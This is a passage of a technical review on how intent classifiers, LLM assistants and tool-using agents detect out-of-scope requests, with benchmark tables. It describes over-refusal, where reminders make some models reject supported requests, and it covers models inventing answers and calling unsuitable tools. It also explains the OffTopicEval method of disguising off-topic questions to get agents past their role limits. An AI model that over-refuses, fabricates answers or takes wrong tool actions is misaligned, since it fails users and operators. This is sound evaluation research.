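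With 40 intents, giving the model five examples per intent instead of one raised in-scope accuracy from 76.5% to 86.8% but cut out-of-scope recall from 45.6% to 32.8%. With 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4's in-scope accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-3.5, but its out-of-scope recall was only one percentage point higher.

### GPT-4o and near requests

Sali and Toraman tested GPT-4o on six datasets, hiding half of the intents in each. Three datasets were public, and three came from real applications in banking, insurance and telecommunications. The hidden intents in Banking77 and the insurance data are near out-of-scope requests because they share a single subject with the supported ones. CLINC150 is easier because its intents cover ten subjects.

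The researchers compared ten methods. The baseline was a small classifier that rejected any request when its confidence was below 0.9. In a second design, GPT-4o chose from the whole list of intents, with or without examples. In a third, the small classifier picked one intent, and GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether the request belonged to it. The yes-or-no prompt had three versions: a balanced one, a sceptical one that stressed subtle differences, and one that added examples from the classifier's second and third choices for contrast.

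Each cell gives out-of-scope recall, followed by F1 on the supported intents.

| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a threshold | 42.5 / 92.7 | 56.0 / 95.9 | 85.6 / 72.3 |
| GPT-4o, whole list, names only | 66.0 / 77.2 | 82.9 / 88.5 | 80.7 / 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, whole list, up to 10 examples per intent | 54.9 / 90.6 | 87.1 / 94.8 | 70.7 / 91.1 |
| Classifier, then balanced question | 62.7 / 93.0 | 96.8 / 95.8 | 79.8 / 86.4 |
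| Classifier, then sceptical question | 84.0 / 89.7 | 99.4 / 90.5 | 85.6 / 82.3 |
| Classifier, then contrasting examples | 70.7 / 93.3 | 96.4 / 95.5 | 90.2 / 85.7 |

On Banking77, GPT-4o missed a third of the near out-of-scope requests when given only the intent names. Its out-of-scope F1 was 71.6, not far above the score of about 67 for rejecting every request. Adding examples again helped with supported requests but hurt detection. The published scores imply that false rejections fell from about 18% of supported requests to 4% or 5%, while out-of-scope recall dropped by 11 points.

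The sceptical question had the opposite effect, raising recall on Banking77 by 21 points over the balanced question and increasing the implied false rejections from about 5% to 12%. The prompt's wording therefore acts rather like a threshold, but one that an operator can't adjust in small, predictable steps.

Long lists still hurt GPT-4o, though less than they hurt GPT-3.5. With ten examples per intent, GPT-4o's recall on CLINC150 fell from 91.0% to 78.1% as the list grew from 37 to 112 intents. On the insurance data, it fell from 87.9% to 63.7% as the list grew from 17 to 51. With the balanced yes-or-no question, which mentions only one intent, recall on CLINC150 fell by just three points.

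Asking about a single intent also helped weaker models. On CLINC150, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-70B caught about 55% of unsupported requests when choosing from the whole list, and 95% or more when answering the balanced question.

However, the yes-or-no design depends on the small classifier picking the right intent. If a customer asks about an exchange rate and the classifier picks "transfer money", GPT-4o correctly answers "no", and the system rejects a request it could have handled.

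### Shortening the list

A compromise is to show the model a few plausible intents rather than one or all of them. Sali and Toraman used embeddings to find the five intents closest to each request. On Banking77, this lowered recall from 66.0% to 58.9% when the prompt contained only intent names, and raised it from 54.9% to 58.6% when the prompt included ten examples per intent.

Castillo-López and colleagues shortened the list in their study of conversations between several people. They trained five copies of BERT on ten examples per intent. If the copies' probabilities varied too much, the system passed the message to a language model with only the most likely intents, added in order of BERT's probabilities until they totalled at least 85%. This removed about half of the intents for the hospital receptionist robot and four-fifths for the television scripts, and kept the right intent on the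 list slightly more than 90% of the time. When the right intent was missing, a language model that correctly answered "none of these" would cause a false rejection.

On the hospital data, the shorter list raised the out-of-scope F1 of all three combinations, from 13.3 to 40.5 with Mixtral, from 33.3 to 45.0 with DeepSeek-R1, and from 0 to 12.1 with Llama-3. BERT alone scored 40.7. In such a small test, the gap between BERT and the best combination could easily be due to chance. On the much larger set of television scripts, shortening the list barely changed DeepSeek-R1's score (28.5 to 29.5) and slightly lowered Llama-3's.

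### Broad intents and vague names

How the developer divides the work into intents also matters. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) wrote requests for 20 narrow intents about shopping for products such as laptops. One intent covered requests for laptops within a budget, for example, and another covered those with good reviews. They then merged up to five narrow intents into a broader one and varied the number of intents in the prompt.

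The language models became worse at detecting out-of-scope requests as the intents became broader and as the list grew. Their performance fell more than that of SetFit, a small trained classifier. Broader intents hardly affected the language models' accuracy on supported requests, so a developer who tested only those would not notice the problem. A bank therefore has a reason to list "report a lost card" and "order a replacement card" separately rather than as "card services", which a model could reasonably apply to a request for a card service the bank doesn't offer.

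Splitting intents makes the list longer, though, which also hurts detection. Overlapping names cause further errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small open models on lists of supported intents. On a voice-assistant dataset, the most common mistake for 21 of the models was to confuse "play music" with "music query". Models from many developers made this mistake, so the labels are a more likely cause than any one model. Adding a sentence to describe each intent, including what it does not cover, might help more than switching models.

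Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt compared two ways of wording the "none" option in *Prompting for the Unknown* (2026), using four open models and three intent datasets. With the implicit prompt, the model had to name the request's class, or answer "unknown" if unsure. With the explicit prompt, it only had to say whether the request was an outlier, and the intent was chosen with another prompt. The explicit prompt had higher recall but lower precision. The implicit prompt might therefore suit an assistant that passes rejected requests to staff, because they would spend less time on requests the assistant could have handled.

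### Tests of 2026 models

Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, tested six commercial models available in October 2026. Each model received a text and a list of four to nine options, plus the option "None of these". The right option was missing from the list in half of the 900 cases.

One test mixed everyday requests with support tickets. In the other two, the model had to assign support tickets to queues. In one of these two, the cases without a right answer were real tickets whose queue Marín had removed from the list, which makes them near requests. In the other, they were film reviews and newsgroup posts. The table gives the share of correct decisions, including correct rejections. The last column gives the share of removed-queue tickets that the model assigned to a wrong queue with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

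| Model | Mixed requests | Own queue removed | Unrelated texts | Confident mistakes, own queue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.7% | 16.0% | 66.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 17.3% | 67.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7% | 18.7% | 69.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.3% | 20.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.7% | 19.0% | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.0% | 21.0% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

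A program that always answered "None of these" would be right half the time in every test. When the list included queues similar to the missing one, all six models were right less than 25% of the time. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, made 63 correct decisions in 300 cases, so it rejected at most 42% of the 150 tickets whose queue was missing.

The true figure is probably much lower. Claude Opus 5.5 made 209 correct decisions in the test with unrelated texts. At most 150 of these were rejections, so it chose the right queue for at least 59 tickets. In the removed-queue test, it made only 56 correct decisions in total. If it chose queues about as well there, it rejected hardly any of the tickets whose queue had been removed.

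These tickets may be unusually hard to sort. If Opus rejected nearly all the unrelated texts, it chose the official queue for only about 40% of the other tickets. Many tickets may have reasonably fit several queues, in which case "None of these" was not the only sensible answer once the official queue was removed. Models score much higher on the mixed test, but a language model helped write it, and its cases may be tidier than real requests.

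The last column is relevant to setting a threshold on a model's stated confidence. A threshold of 0.9 would have stopped nearly all of the Claude models' mistakes on tickets with a missing queue, but would have let through more than half of these tickets with every GPT model.

### The cost of asking every time

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* also measured delay and price. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 981 milliseconds for a typical request and 1.8 seconds or more for the slowest 5%, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds on the researchers' computer. Haiku cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests, so a service like Ryt Bank's, with 80,000 transactions a month, would pay about $20 a month if each transaction needed one call. The extra second of delay is likely to matter more to a bank than that price.

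Larger models can be slower. In Marín's test, the typical delay ranged from 0.8 seconds for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.3 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Many developers use a cascade, in which a small classifier classifies the easy requests and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. Arora and colleagues built one from SetFit and Claude 3 Haiku. For each request, they ran SetFit several times with random parts of the network switched off, and called the language model if the results differed. With ten runs, the average delay fell from 2.3 seconds to 1.0, and the average F1 across six datasets fell from 0.736 to 0.696.

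Cascades save less time when many requests are doubtful. On the hospital data, Castillo-López and colleagues' cascade averaged 2.2 seconds per message, compared with 4.0 seconds for Llama-3 alone and 0.065 seconds for BERT.

### UDRIL

Zaera and colleagues designed a cascade called UDRIL for an assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Its first stage is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained only to choose among supported intents. Each request then gets a separate score for how doubtful it is, and if the score exceeds a threshold, a language model with 8 billion parameters makes the final decision.

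The doubt score comes from NNK-Means, which learns a set of representative points from the embeddings of the training requests. When a new request arrives, the method approximates its embedding by adding together positive amounts of these points. The reconstruction error is the difference between the embedding and this approximation. For example, with just two representative points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a request at (0.6, 0.3) is 0.6 of the first plus 0.3 of the second, so its error is 0. A request at (0.6, −0.5) would need a negative amount of the second point, so the closest the method can get is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.5.

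The language model, Llama 3.1-8B, receives descriptions of only the classifier's three most likely intents. It either picks one or labels the request out of scope.

#### Making rejection examples from supported requests

Zaera and colleagues had to teach Llama to reject requests without using any out-of-scope examples, so they turned each supported training request into two exercises. Suppose the request is "send Mike RM10", labelled "transfer money". In the first exercise, Llama is given the classifier's three most likely intents and learns to answer "transfer money". In the second, it is given three intents drawn at random from all the others, such as "card arrival", "exchange rate" and "change PIN", and learns to answer "out of scope".

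The request is supported in both exercises, and only the options change, so Llama can't succeed by learning what unsupported requests look like. It has to compare the request with the descriptions. This may be why a model tuned with one HINT3 chatbot's descriptions did about as well on the other two chatbots as models tuned with those chatbots' own descriptions. The method also uses only five training requests per intent.

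But the random options are probably too easy. Three intents drawn from a long list will usually have little to do with the request, whereas in use Llama is given the three that the classifier ranks closest. A harder exercise would remove the right intent and keep its nearest neighbours. Marín trained ZeroPoint, a small model for choosing from lists, partly in this way. The right option was missing from 30% of its training lists, and half of all the lists used easily confused options. Even so, in one test it could not distinguish tickets whose correct queue was missing from the list from other tickets (an AUROC of 0.508). Further training on 1,000 labelled tickets raised the AUROC to 0.705, so examples from the service itself seem hard to replace.

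#### Results

Zaera and colleagues tried three doubt thresholds and also sent every request to Llama. The table gives overall F1 on their company's data and average F1 across the three HINT3 chatbots.

| Requests sent to Llama | Company data, untuned | Company data, tuned | HINT3, untuned | HINT3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.607 | 0.722 |
| Moderate number | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.624 | 0.752 |
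| Many | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.628 | 0.761 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.850 | 0.623 | 0.757 |

Sending more requests to the untuned Llama steadily lowered the score on the company's data. The small classifier had learned from the company's own labelled requests and was often right, so the general-purpose model had more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With tuning, the amount of traffic sent to Llama made little difference on this data.

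When every request went to Llama, tuning raised out-of-scope recall on the company's data from 0.403 to 0.698 and in-scope accuracy from 0.768 to 0.856. Out-of-scope precision stayed near 0.51. But on HINT3, tuning lowered in-scope accuracy for all three chatbots by 0.2 to 6.3 points.

### Choosing first and checking afterwards

In Arora and colleagues' two-step method, Mistral-7B first chooses a supported intent from a list with no "none" option, without being asked whether the request is in scope. The system then compares the model's internal representation of the request with its representations of that intent's training examples, and rejects the request if the average cosine similarity is too low.

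*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that cosine distance between a language model's representations of inputs can detect unfamiliar ones effectively with only one example per class. The check is fairly quick, adding about 300 milliseconds, because the model reads the request without generating any text.

The table compares the two-step method with an ordinary prompt to the same model on the HINT3 chatbots. Each cell shows out-of-scope recall, then in-scope accuracy.

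| Chatbot | Ordinary prompt | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 0.465 / 0.842 | 0.715 / 0.767 |
| Curekart | 0.376 / 0.863 | 0.782 / 0.736 |
| Powerplay11 | 0.205 / 0.689 | 0.950 / 0.411 |

On Powerplay11, overall accuracy rose from 0.357 to 0.780, even though in-scope accuracy fell. Arora and colleagues note that an operator could choose a threshold that limits the drop in in-scope accuracy but lowers recall somewhat.

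UDRIL was more balanced on Powerplay11. On Curekart, it caught slightly fewer out-of-scope requests than the two-step method (0.744 against 0.782) but handled more supported requests correctly (0.830 against 0.736).

### Requests the language model never sees

In a cascade like UDRIL, the language model never receives requests that the first stage accepts confidently. The cascade's out-of-scope recall is therefore the share of unsupported requests that the first stage passes on, multiplied by the share of those that the language model rejects. If the first stage passes on 70% of unsupported requests and the language model rejects 90% of those, recall is 63%. Even a perfect language model could not raise it above 70%.

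Zaera and colleagues measured the share of out-of-scope requests that UDRIL passed on to the language model. Depending on the threshold, this was 70% to 96% for Curekart, 84% to 98% for SOFMattress and 79% to 98% for Powerplay11. At the threshold that saved the most calls to the model, nearly a third of Curekart's out-of-scope requests received an answer without being checked by the model.

Near out-of-scope requests are probably over-represented among those that go undetected, because their embeddings often lie among those of supported requests, where the reconstruction error is low. The language model could compare such a request with the intent's description, but the cascade never sends it the request.

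Grote and colleagues compared the mistakes of language models with those of small trained classifiers. The correlation was 0.50 on known intents but only 0.14 on unknown intents, where each kind of model often caught requests that the other missed. A cascade benefits from this difference only when its first stage has low confidence, so it loses some of the value of using two kinds of model.

Castillo-López and colleagues' cascade has the same limit, but more severely. BERT alone rejected every message it classified with low confidence. The cascade sent only those messages to the language model, which could accept them, so adding the language model could remove rejections but not add any. On the television scripts, out-of-scope F1 fell from 49.4 with BERT alone to 28.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 8.7 with Llama-3, when both language models were given the full list.

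An operator can measure how often the first stage wrongly accepts out-of-scope requests by having people label a random sample of the requests it accepted with confidence. Production logs alone would not show these errors, because the system records them as ordinary successes. Lowering the doubt threshold reduces the errors but sends more requests to the slower model.

Sali and Toraman's yes-or-no design has no such gap, since GPT-4o checks every request, including those the classifier is sure about. The usual objection to checking every request is the delay, which newer models reduce. Decision models take a list of options and return a probability for each without generating text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one family, with 2 to 29 billion parameters, whose typical delays on a single graphics processor range from 7 to 71 milliseconds. In Marín's comparison,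 a decision model called Strands Decider 2B took 93 milliseconds and was correct 58.6% of the time overall, about the same as the large commercial models. At that speed a bank could check every request. But when a ticket's own queue was missing from the list, Strands Decider was correct 21.7% of the time, no better than the others.

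## Agents whose scope is set by instructions or by a list of tools

Many assistants built on language models have no list of intents. Instead, a developer gives a general-purpose model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The developer may also give it tools for looking up information or carrying out tasks. The model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and parameter values, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer.

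A classifier can only choose among its labels, but a language model can write an answer to almost any request. It stays within its scope only if it follows its instructions, which can't mention every request. BankHelper, the fictional assistant in *OffTopicEval*, may explain card activation but not give tax advice, and the model has to infer whether it may explain why a shop abroad declined a card.

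A list of tools sets a different kind of limit. An agent without a loan tool cannot arrange a loan, though it can still write about loans. Even when an agent has a tool, some uses of it may be out of scope. An agent that looks up customer records to answer balance questions could use the same access to compile a marketing list, which the bank may forbid.

### Keeping an agent to its role

OffTopicEval tests 21 fictional agents on 20 open models and six closed ones. Each agent is defined by a system prompt that describes its role, what it may and may not do, how to resist manipulation and what to reply when a request is out of scope.

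ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each agent, and three annotators had to agree that each one was in scope. The out-of-scope questions were 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to law. Most of these are far out of scope, which makes them easier to recognise. For a harder test, a Llama model rewrote each exam question to look like a request the agent handles, while keeping the underlying question.

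The overall score is the harmonic mean of A and R, 2AR / (A + R), where A is the share of in-scope questions the agent accepts and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. An agent that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of in-scope questions and refused 69.7% of plain and 4.2% of disguised out-of-scope ones, so R was 37.0% and its score was 53.9.

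Because R is an average, an agent that refused no disguised questions could still score 67 by accepting every in-scope question and refusing every plain off-topic one. The table therefore also gives the components of R for the English questions.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B (open) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
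| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

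In OffTopicEval, Llama-3.3 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3 235B refused an average of 88% of plain off-topic questions but only 17% of disguised ones, so they failed to refuse about 83% of the disguised questions. The paper's introduction gives this failure rate as 70.72%, but that figure is the drop in refusal rate from plain to disguised questions, in percentage points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did far better, so not all language models have this weakness. But the researchers got a GPT-5 agent and a Claude Opus 4 agent to answer a coding question outside their roles by disguising it further. They caution that a high score doesn't prove an agent is safe to deploy.

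Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite weakness. It answered most plain exam questions but refused most disguised ones, possibly because these looked more like the manipulation its prompt warned about.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Five of the seven Qwen-3 models tested both ways refused fewer plain off-topic questions when they reasoned first. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 37.9%. But the 30-billion-parameter model's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 24.0% to 93.1%, and its score of 88.6 was the highest of any open model.

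### How much the instructions matter

The researchers also cut the system prompts down to their first paragraph and restored the rest one paragraph at a time, up to eight. With one paragraph, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. This rose to 85% with six paragraphs, then fell to 71% with all eight. Mistral's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 7% to 84% over the first six paragraphs, but its acceptance rate on in-scope questions fell from 91% to 78%. For both models, restoring the fifth paragraph produced the largest single gain.

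The same model can also behave very differently in different roles. Llama-3.3 70B refused 69% of disguised questions as a human-resources assistant, but averaged 4% across all 21 agents. If both tests used the same settings, the other 20 agents refused about 1% on average. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's average score and has to test the agent with its own prompt.

A reminder after the user's message can also strengthen the instructions. OffTopicEval compares two such reminders. The first is an instruction to restate the request in its shortest form before responding, which should remove wording that disguises an out-of-scope request. The second is an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Each cell in the table gives the overall score, then the percentage of in-scope questions accepted.

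| Model | No reminder | Restate the request | Focus on the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 / 99.6 | 77.3 / 91.4 | 95.0 / 98.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 / 84.6 | 83.2 / 88.6 | 91.9 / 86.2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3 / 95.1 | 88.6 / 90.8 | 86.8 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.0 / 73.1 | 84.6 / 76.3 | 88.7 / 79.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 / 73.7 | 57.5 / 92.7 | 51.2 / 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 / 99.1 | 92.2 / 98.4 | 91.9 / 98.2 |
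| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 / 96.7 | 83.6 / 81.9 | 71.4 / 56.6 |

The reminder about the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's score by 41 points with almost no loss on in-scope questions. The same reminder made Gemma-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject large numbers of supported requests. In Hindi, it cut Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions from 67% to 19%. Taken literally, the reminder instructs the model to forget the user's request, which may explain some of these refusals. Like the sceptical prompt in Sali and Toraman's tests, a reminder can shift the balance between the two kinds of error, and developers can only find out by how much through testing.

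### Whether a harmless answer matters

If a bank's assistant answers a biology question correctly, the customer is no worse off and the bank loses only a little computing time, so it is reasonable to question whether this is a safety failure.

OffTopicEval replies that the off-topic questions test control. It argues that a company cannot trust an agent to follow more complicated policies if the agent can't recognise that an exam question is outside its role. It compares the risk to the case in which Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had told a customer. That comparison is rather weak, because the mistake was about the airline's own fares, which the chatbot was meant to discuss.

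One of their experiments gives the argument some support. They took disguised out-of-scope questions that a human-resources agent had answered and followed each with another out-of-scope question. After answering the first, Llama-3.3 70B refused 53% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%, and 3% of disguised ones, down from 69%. Mistral still refused nearly all plain questions, but it refused only 29% of disguised ones, down from 93%. So one harmless out-of-scope answer can make later refusals less likely in the same conversation.

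But the later questions were also exam questions, so the experiment did not test whether an agent that answers them becomes more willing to give tax advice or carry out a forbidden transaction. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain questions and still refused most of the disguised ones, which is also evidence against using plain questions as a general test of control. How much an off-topic answer matters probably depends on the agent, since one that can only write text has less opportunity to do damage than one that can move money.

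### A profile of what the agent is for

An operator can also put a guardrail in front of the agent, as Ryt Bank does. The guardrail needs information about the agent's purpose to judge scope. A request to analyse a suspicious email might be routine for a security agent but out of scope for a travel agent.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, supply that information in an Intent Profile. A language model compiles the profile from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, with the same order of priority as in Microsoft's earlier report. The profile has five parts:

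- the agent's purpose
- the tasks it may perform
- the tools it may use, and under what conditions
- the data it may use
- its boundaries, including when to refuse or escalate

The guardrail then sorts each request into one of four classes. A benign request fits the profile. An out-of-scope request doesn't fit but has no hostile purpose. For example, a user might ask a travel assistant limited to France for a Rome itinerary. An abusive request is a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something outside the profile, and a malicious request aims to carry out an explicit attack.

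To test this, Copty and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic samples for 35 agents. They fixed the correct class of each sample before GPT-5.4 wrote the text. Automatic checks and a second model, MAI-Thinking-1, removed unsuitable samples, leaving 887, of which 239 were out of scope. People reviewed 100 of the accepted samples and agreed with 98 of the labels.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the samples with three different amounts of background information. The table gives its F1 scores.

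| Information about the agent | Out of scope | Benign | Abusive | Malicious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 60% | 70% | 41% | 43% |
| Original policies, role and configuration | 8% | 64% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| Intent Profile | 76% | 82% | 86% | 72% | 79% |

With the profile, the classifier's recall on out-of-scope requests rose by 74 percentage points. The original documents barely helped, even though everything in the profile was derived from them. Of the 74 points, 56 came from requests that the classifier had previously labelled benign, so the profile did more than help it choose between similar labels such as "out of scope" and "abusive".

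Copty and colleagues attribute the improvement to the profile's structure, which states boundaries that may be implicit in the original documents or scattered across them. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because MAI-Thinking-1 compiled the profiles and so did some of the reasoning in advance. It also helped decide which samples to keep, so the test may favour its interpretation of each agent's purpose. A fairer comparison would have the classifier itself summarise the original documents before judging each request.

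Better classification helps users only if it changes the agents' responses, which Copty and colleagues simulated with GPT-5.6-luna. Without protection, the agents fully refused 49% of out-of-scope requests. Adding the profile to the system prompt raised this to 77%, and a filter that used the profile to rewrite or block incoming text raised it to 85%. The share of benign requests that the agents fulfilled fell from 97% to 94% with the profile in the prompt and to 91% with the filter.

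If an agent received 10,000 requests, 200 of them out of scope, the filter would at those rates correctly refuse 72 more requests but leave 588 more benign ones unfulfilled. The number left unfulfilled would probably be lower in practice, because only 16% of the test samples were easy and most customers' requests are more straightforward. A filter like this suits an agent that gets many unsupported requests, or one for which a false acceptance has serious consequences.

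The operator compiles the profile once and needs to recompile it only when the agent or its policies change. Copty and colleagues suggest that a small, fast model could then check each request against the profile, but they did not test one.

### Requests that no tool can serve

An agent with tools can respond to an unsupported request by taking the wrong action. Benchmarks for tool use therefore include irrelevance tests, in which none of the tools offered can serve the request. The best known is in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where the model passes if it doesn't call a tool.

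*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) reports an average of 80.2% on this test for leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Open models, including several versions of Qwen and Llama, averaged 62.5%. The leading models thus called a useless tool about one time in five.

BFCL's test is too easy and too lenient to measure scope detection well. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) notes that the test's tools often have little to do with the request, so the mismatch is obvious. The test also checks only whether the model makes a call, so a model with no weather tool passes whether it explains that it can't look up tomorrow's forecast or makes one up.

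When2Call includes out-of-scope requests that are closer to what the tools can do, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves other student records. It distinguishes four behaviours: calling a tool, asking for missing information, stating that the question can't be answered with the available tools, and answering directly. All 3,652 questions require a tool, so any direct answer is made up.

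The table compares the two benchmarks for several models from 2024. Ross and colleagues scored the open models on all the questions by finding which of four prepared answers each model assigned the highest probability. For the GPT models, they used 300 questions and had GPT-4-Turbo classify the free-text replies, including its own.

| Model | BFCL irrelevance | When2Call accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 61.3% |
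| GPT-4-Turbo | 35.6% | 64.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 79.8% | 42.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.1% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4-Turbo was the worst of these models on BFCL's test and the best on When2Call. The Llama models called tools too often. Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call for 57% of the questions that came with no tools. The Qwen and xLAM models often avoided calling a tool, but they rarely responded that they couldn't help and often invented an answer or asked for more information instead.

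In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency to invent answers in simulated office work. In one case, an agent asks a colleague for a list of a meeting's attendees, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The agent doesn't know and should check with its user. In situations like this, GPT-4o made something up 32% of the time and Llama-3.3 70B 50%. These rates are approximate, because the model that judged the responses agreed with human annotators on only about three-quarters of a sample.

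Training can improve these decisions, but it may also make a model too reluctant to use its tools. Ross and colleagues added examples in the style of When2Call to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its BFCL irrelevance score rose from 36.3% to 61.0%, but its accuracy when a tool was needed fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training the model on pairs of good and bad responses to the same request worked better. It raised the irrelevance score to 78.1% without reducing accuracy when a tool was needed, which was 62.5%.

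### Why models call unsuitable tools

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to get back the RM10 they paid Mike, and the only relevant-looking tool makes transfers. The request contains the name and amount the tool needs, so the agent may send Mike another RM10.

A model is more likely to call an unsuitable tool if every detail in the request fits one of the tool's parameters and no parameter is left empty. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency structural alignment bias. In the paper's main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The available tool checks Nintendo Switch games, but the model calls it because it takes a game title and a region.

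To measure the effect, they built 5,050 such mismatches from 101 tool templates. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two models specialised for tool use, ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B. When they paired requests with random tools, no model tried to call a tool more than 0.16% of the time. When the details in the request fitted the tool's parameters, the rate was 10.5% for Watt-Tool and between 34% and 42% for the others. Adding four more matching details raised the rate to 90.4% for Qwen3-14B.

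Earlier tests mostly used random pairings, which make models look much better at rejecting tools than they are. A deployed agent is likely to face harder cases, since a request for a service that a bank doesn't offer will often mention the same accounts, names and amounts as a request for one that it does.

Further tests suggest that the matching details cause the error. Replacing one parameter with another that the request didn't mention cut Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls from 53.4% to 23.2%. Shared wording does not explain the effect, because when Liu and colleagues moved details from the parameters into the tool's description, Qwen3-14B's rate of wrong calls fell from 90.4% to 71.0%, even though the description became more similar to the request.

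Some simple remedies reduced wrong tool calls, but none eliminated them. Telling Qwen3-14B to point out when no tool was suitable lowered the rate of wrong calls from 41.4% to 24.3%. Reasoning before answering lowered it from 50.8% to 29.2% on a smaller set. Showing Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal raised the rate from 30.4% to 63.7%. Larger models were not reliably better, as Qwen3-32B made more wrong calls than the three smaller versions.

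The most effective remedy that didn't require retraining was to adjust the strength of some of the model's attention links, the connections through which it draws on earlier text. Liu and colleagues identified one set of links that helps check whether the tool serves the user's goal and another that helps match the request's details to the tool's parameters. Strengthening the first set and weakening the second cut Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30.4% to 4.3%. On a general test of tool use, its accuracy fell from 71% to 67% for single calls and rose from 62% to 66% for several calls at once. Fine-tuning reduced wrong calls further, to 1.4%, but the test cases closely resembled the training examples.

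All of these models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters. The bias may be much larger or smaller in the largest commercial models, and their users can't adjust the attention links.

### Stopping a call before it runs

An operator can also let the model propose a call and then decide whether to run it. Stopping only the calls about which the model is uncertain can miss unsuitable ones, because a model can be confident about the wrong tool. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B for the area of a triangle when its only tool calculated body-mass index. The model called the tool and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Its uncertainty was too low for any of the usual measures to stop the call.

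T-Lens adds a measure of whether the tool fits the request. It computes this measure from the model's hidden state, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, just before the model writes its answer. Malagnino and colleagues used an existing technique that finds the direction in the hidden state corresponding to a given word. They contrasted six words for a poor fit, such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", with their opposites. They then split the resulting direction into a part related to uncertainty and a part related to applicability, and discarded the remainder. They built the applicability part from word pairs such as "necessary" and "unnecessary".

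For each proposed call, T-Lens computes three numbers: how far the hidden state points in the uncertainty direction (u), how far it points in the applicability direction (a), and how uncertain the model was about the words it generated (e). It expresses each as a number of standard deviations above the average for calls that were needed, written z, and adds them:

s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e).

If the three values were 0.5, 2.4 and 1.2, the total would be 4.1, and a threshold of 3.5 would stop the call. Applicability, at 2.4, would account for more than half of the total, which shows the operator why the call was stopped. The threshold comes from split-conformal calibration on needed calls, so T-Lens requires no examples of inappropriate ones.

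The triangle call scored just above the threshold. Its applicability value was higher than that of about 95% of needed calls. The uncertainty in the generated words was at the 89th percentile, which was too low to stop the call on its own.

The table shows the share of inappropriate calls that each method stops when it blocks 5% of needed calls. The BFCL figures are averages over 14 configurations of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The other two benchmarks used six of these models.

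| Method | BFCL | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
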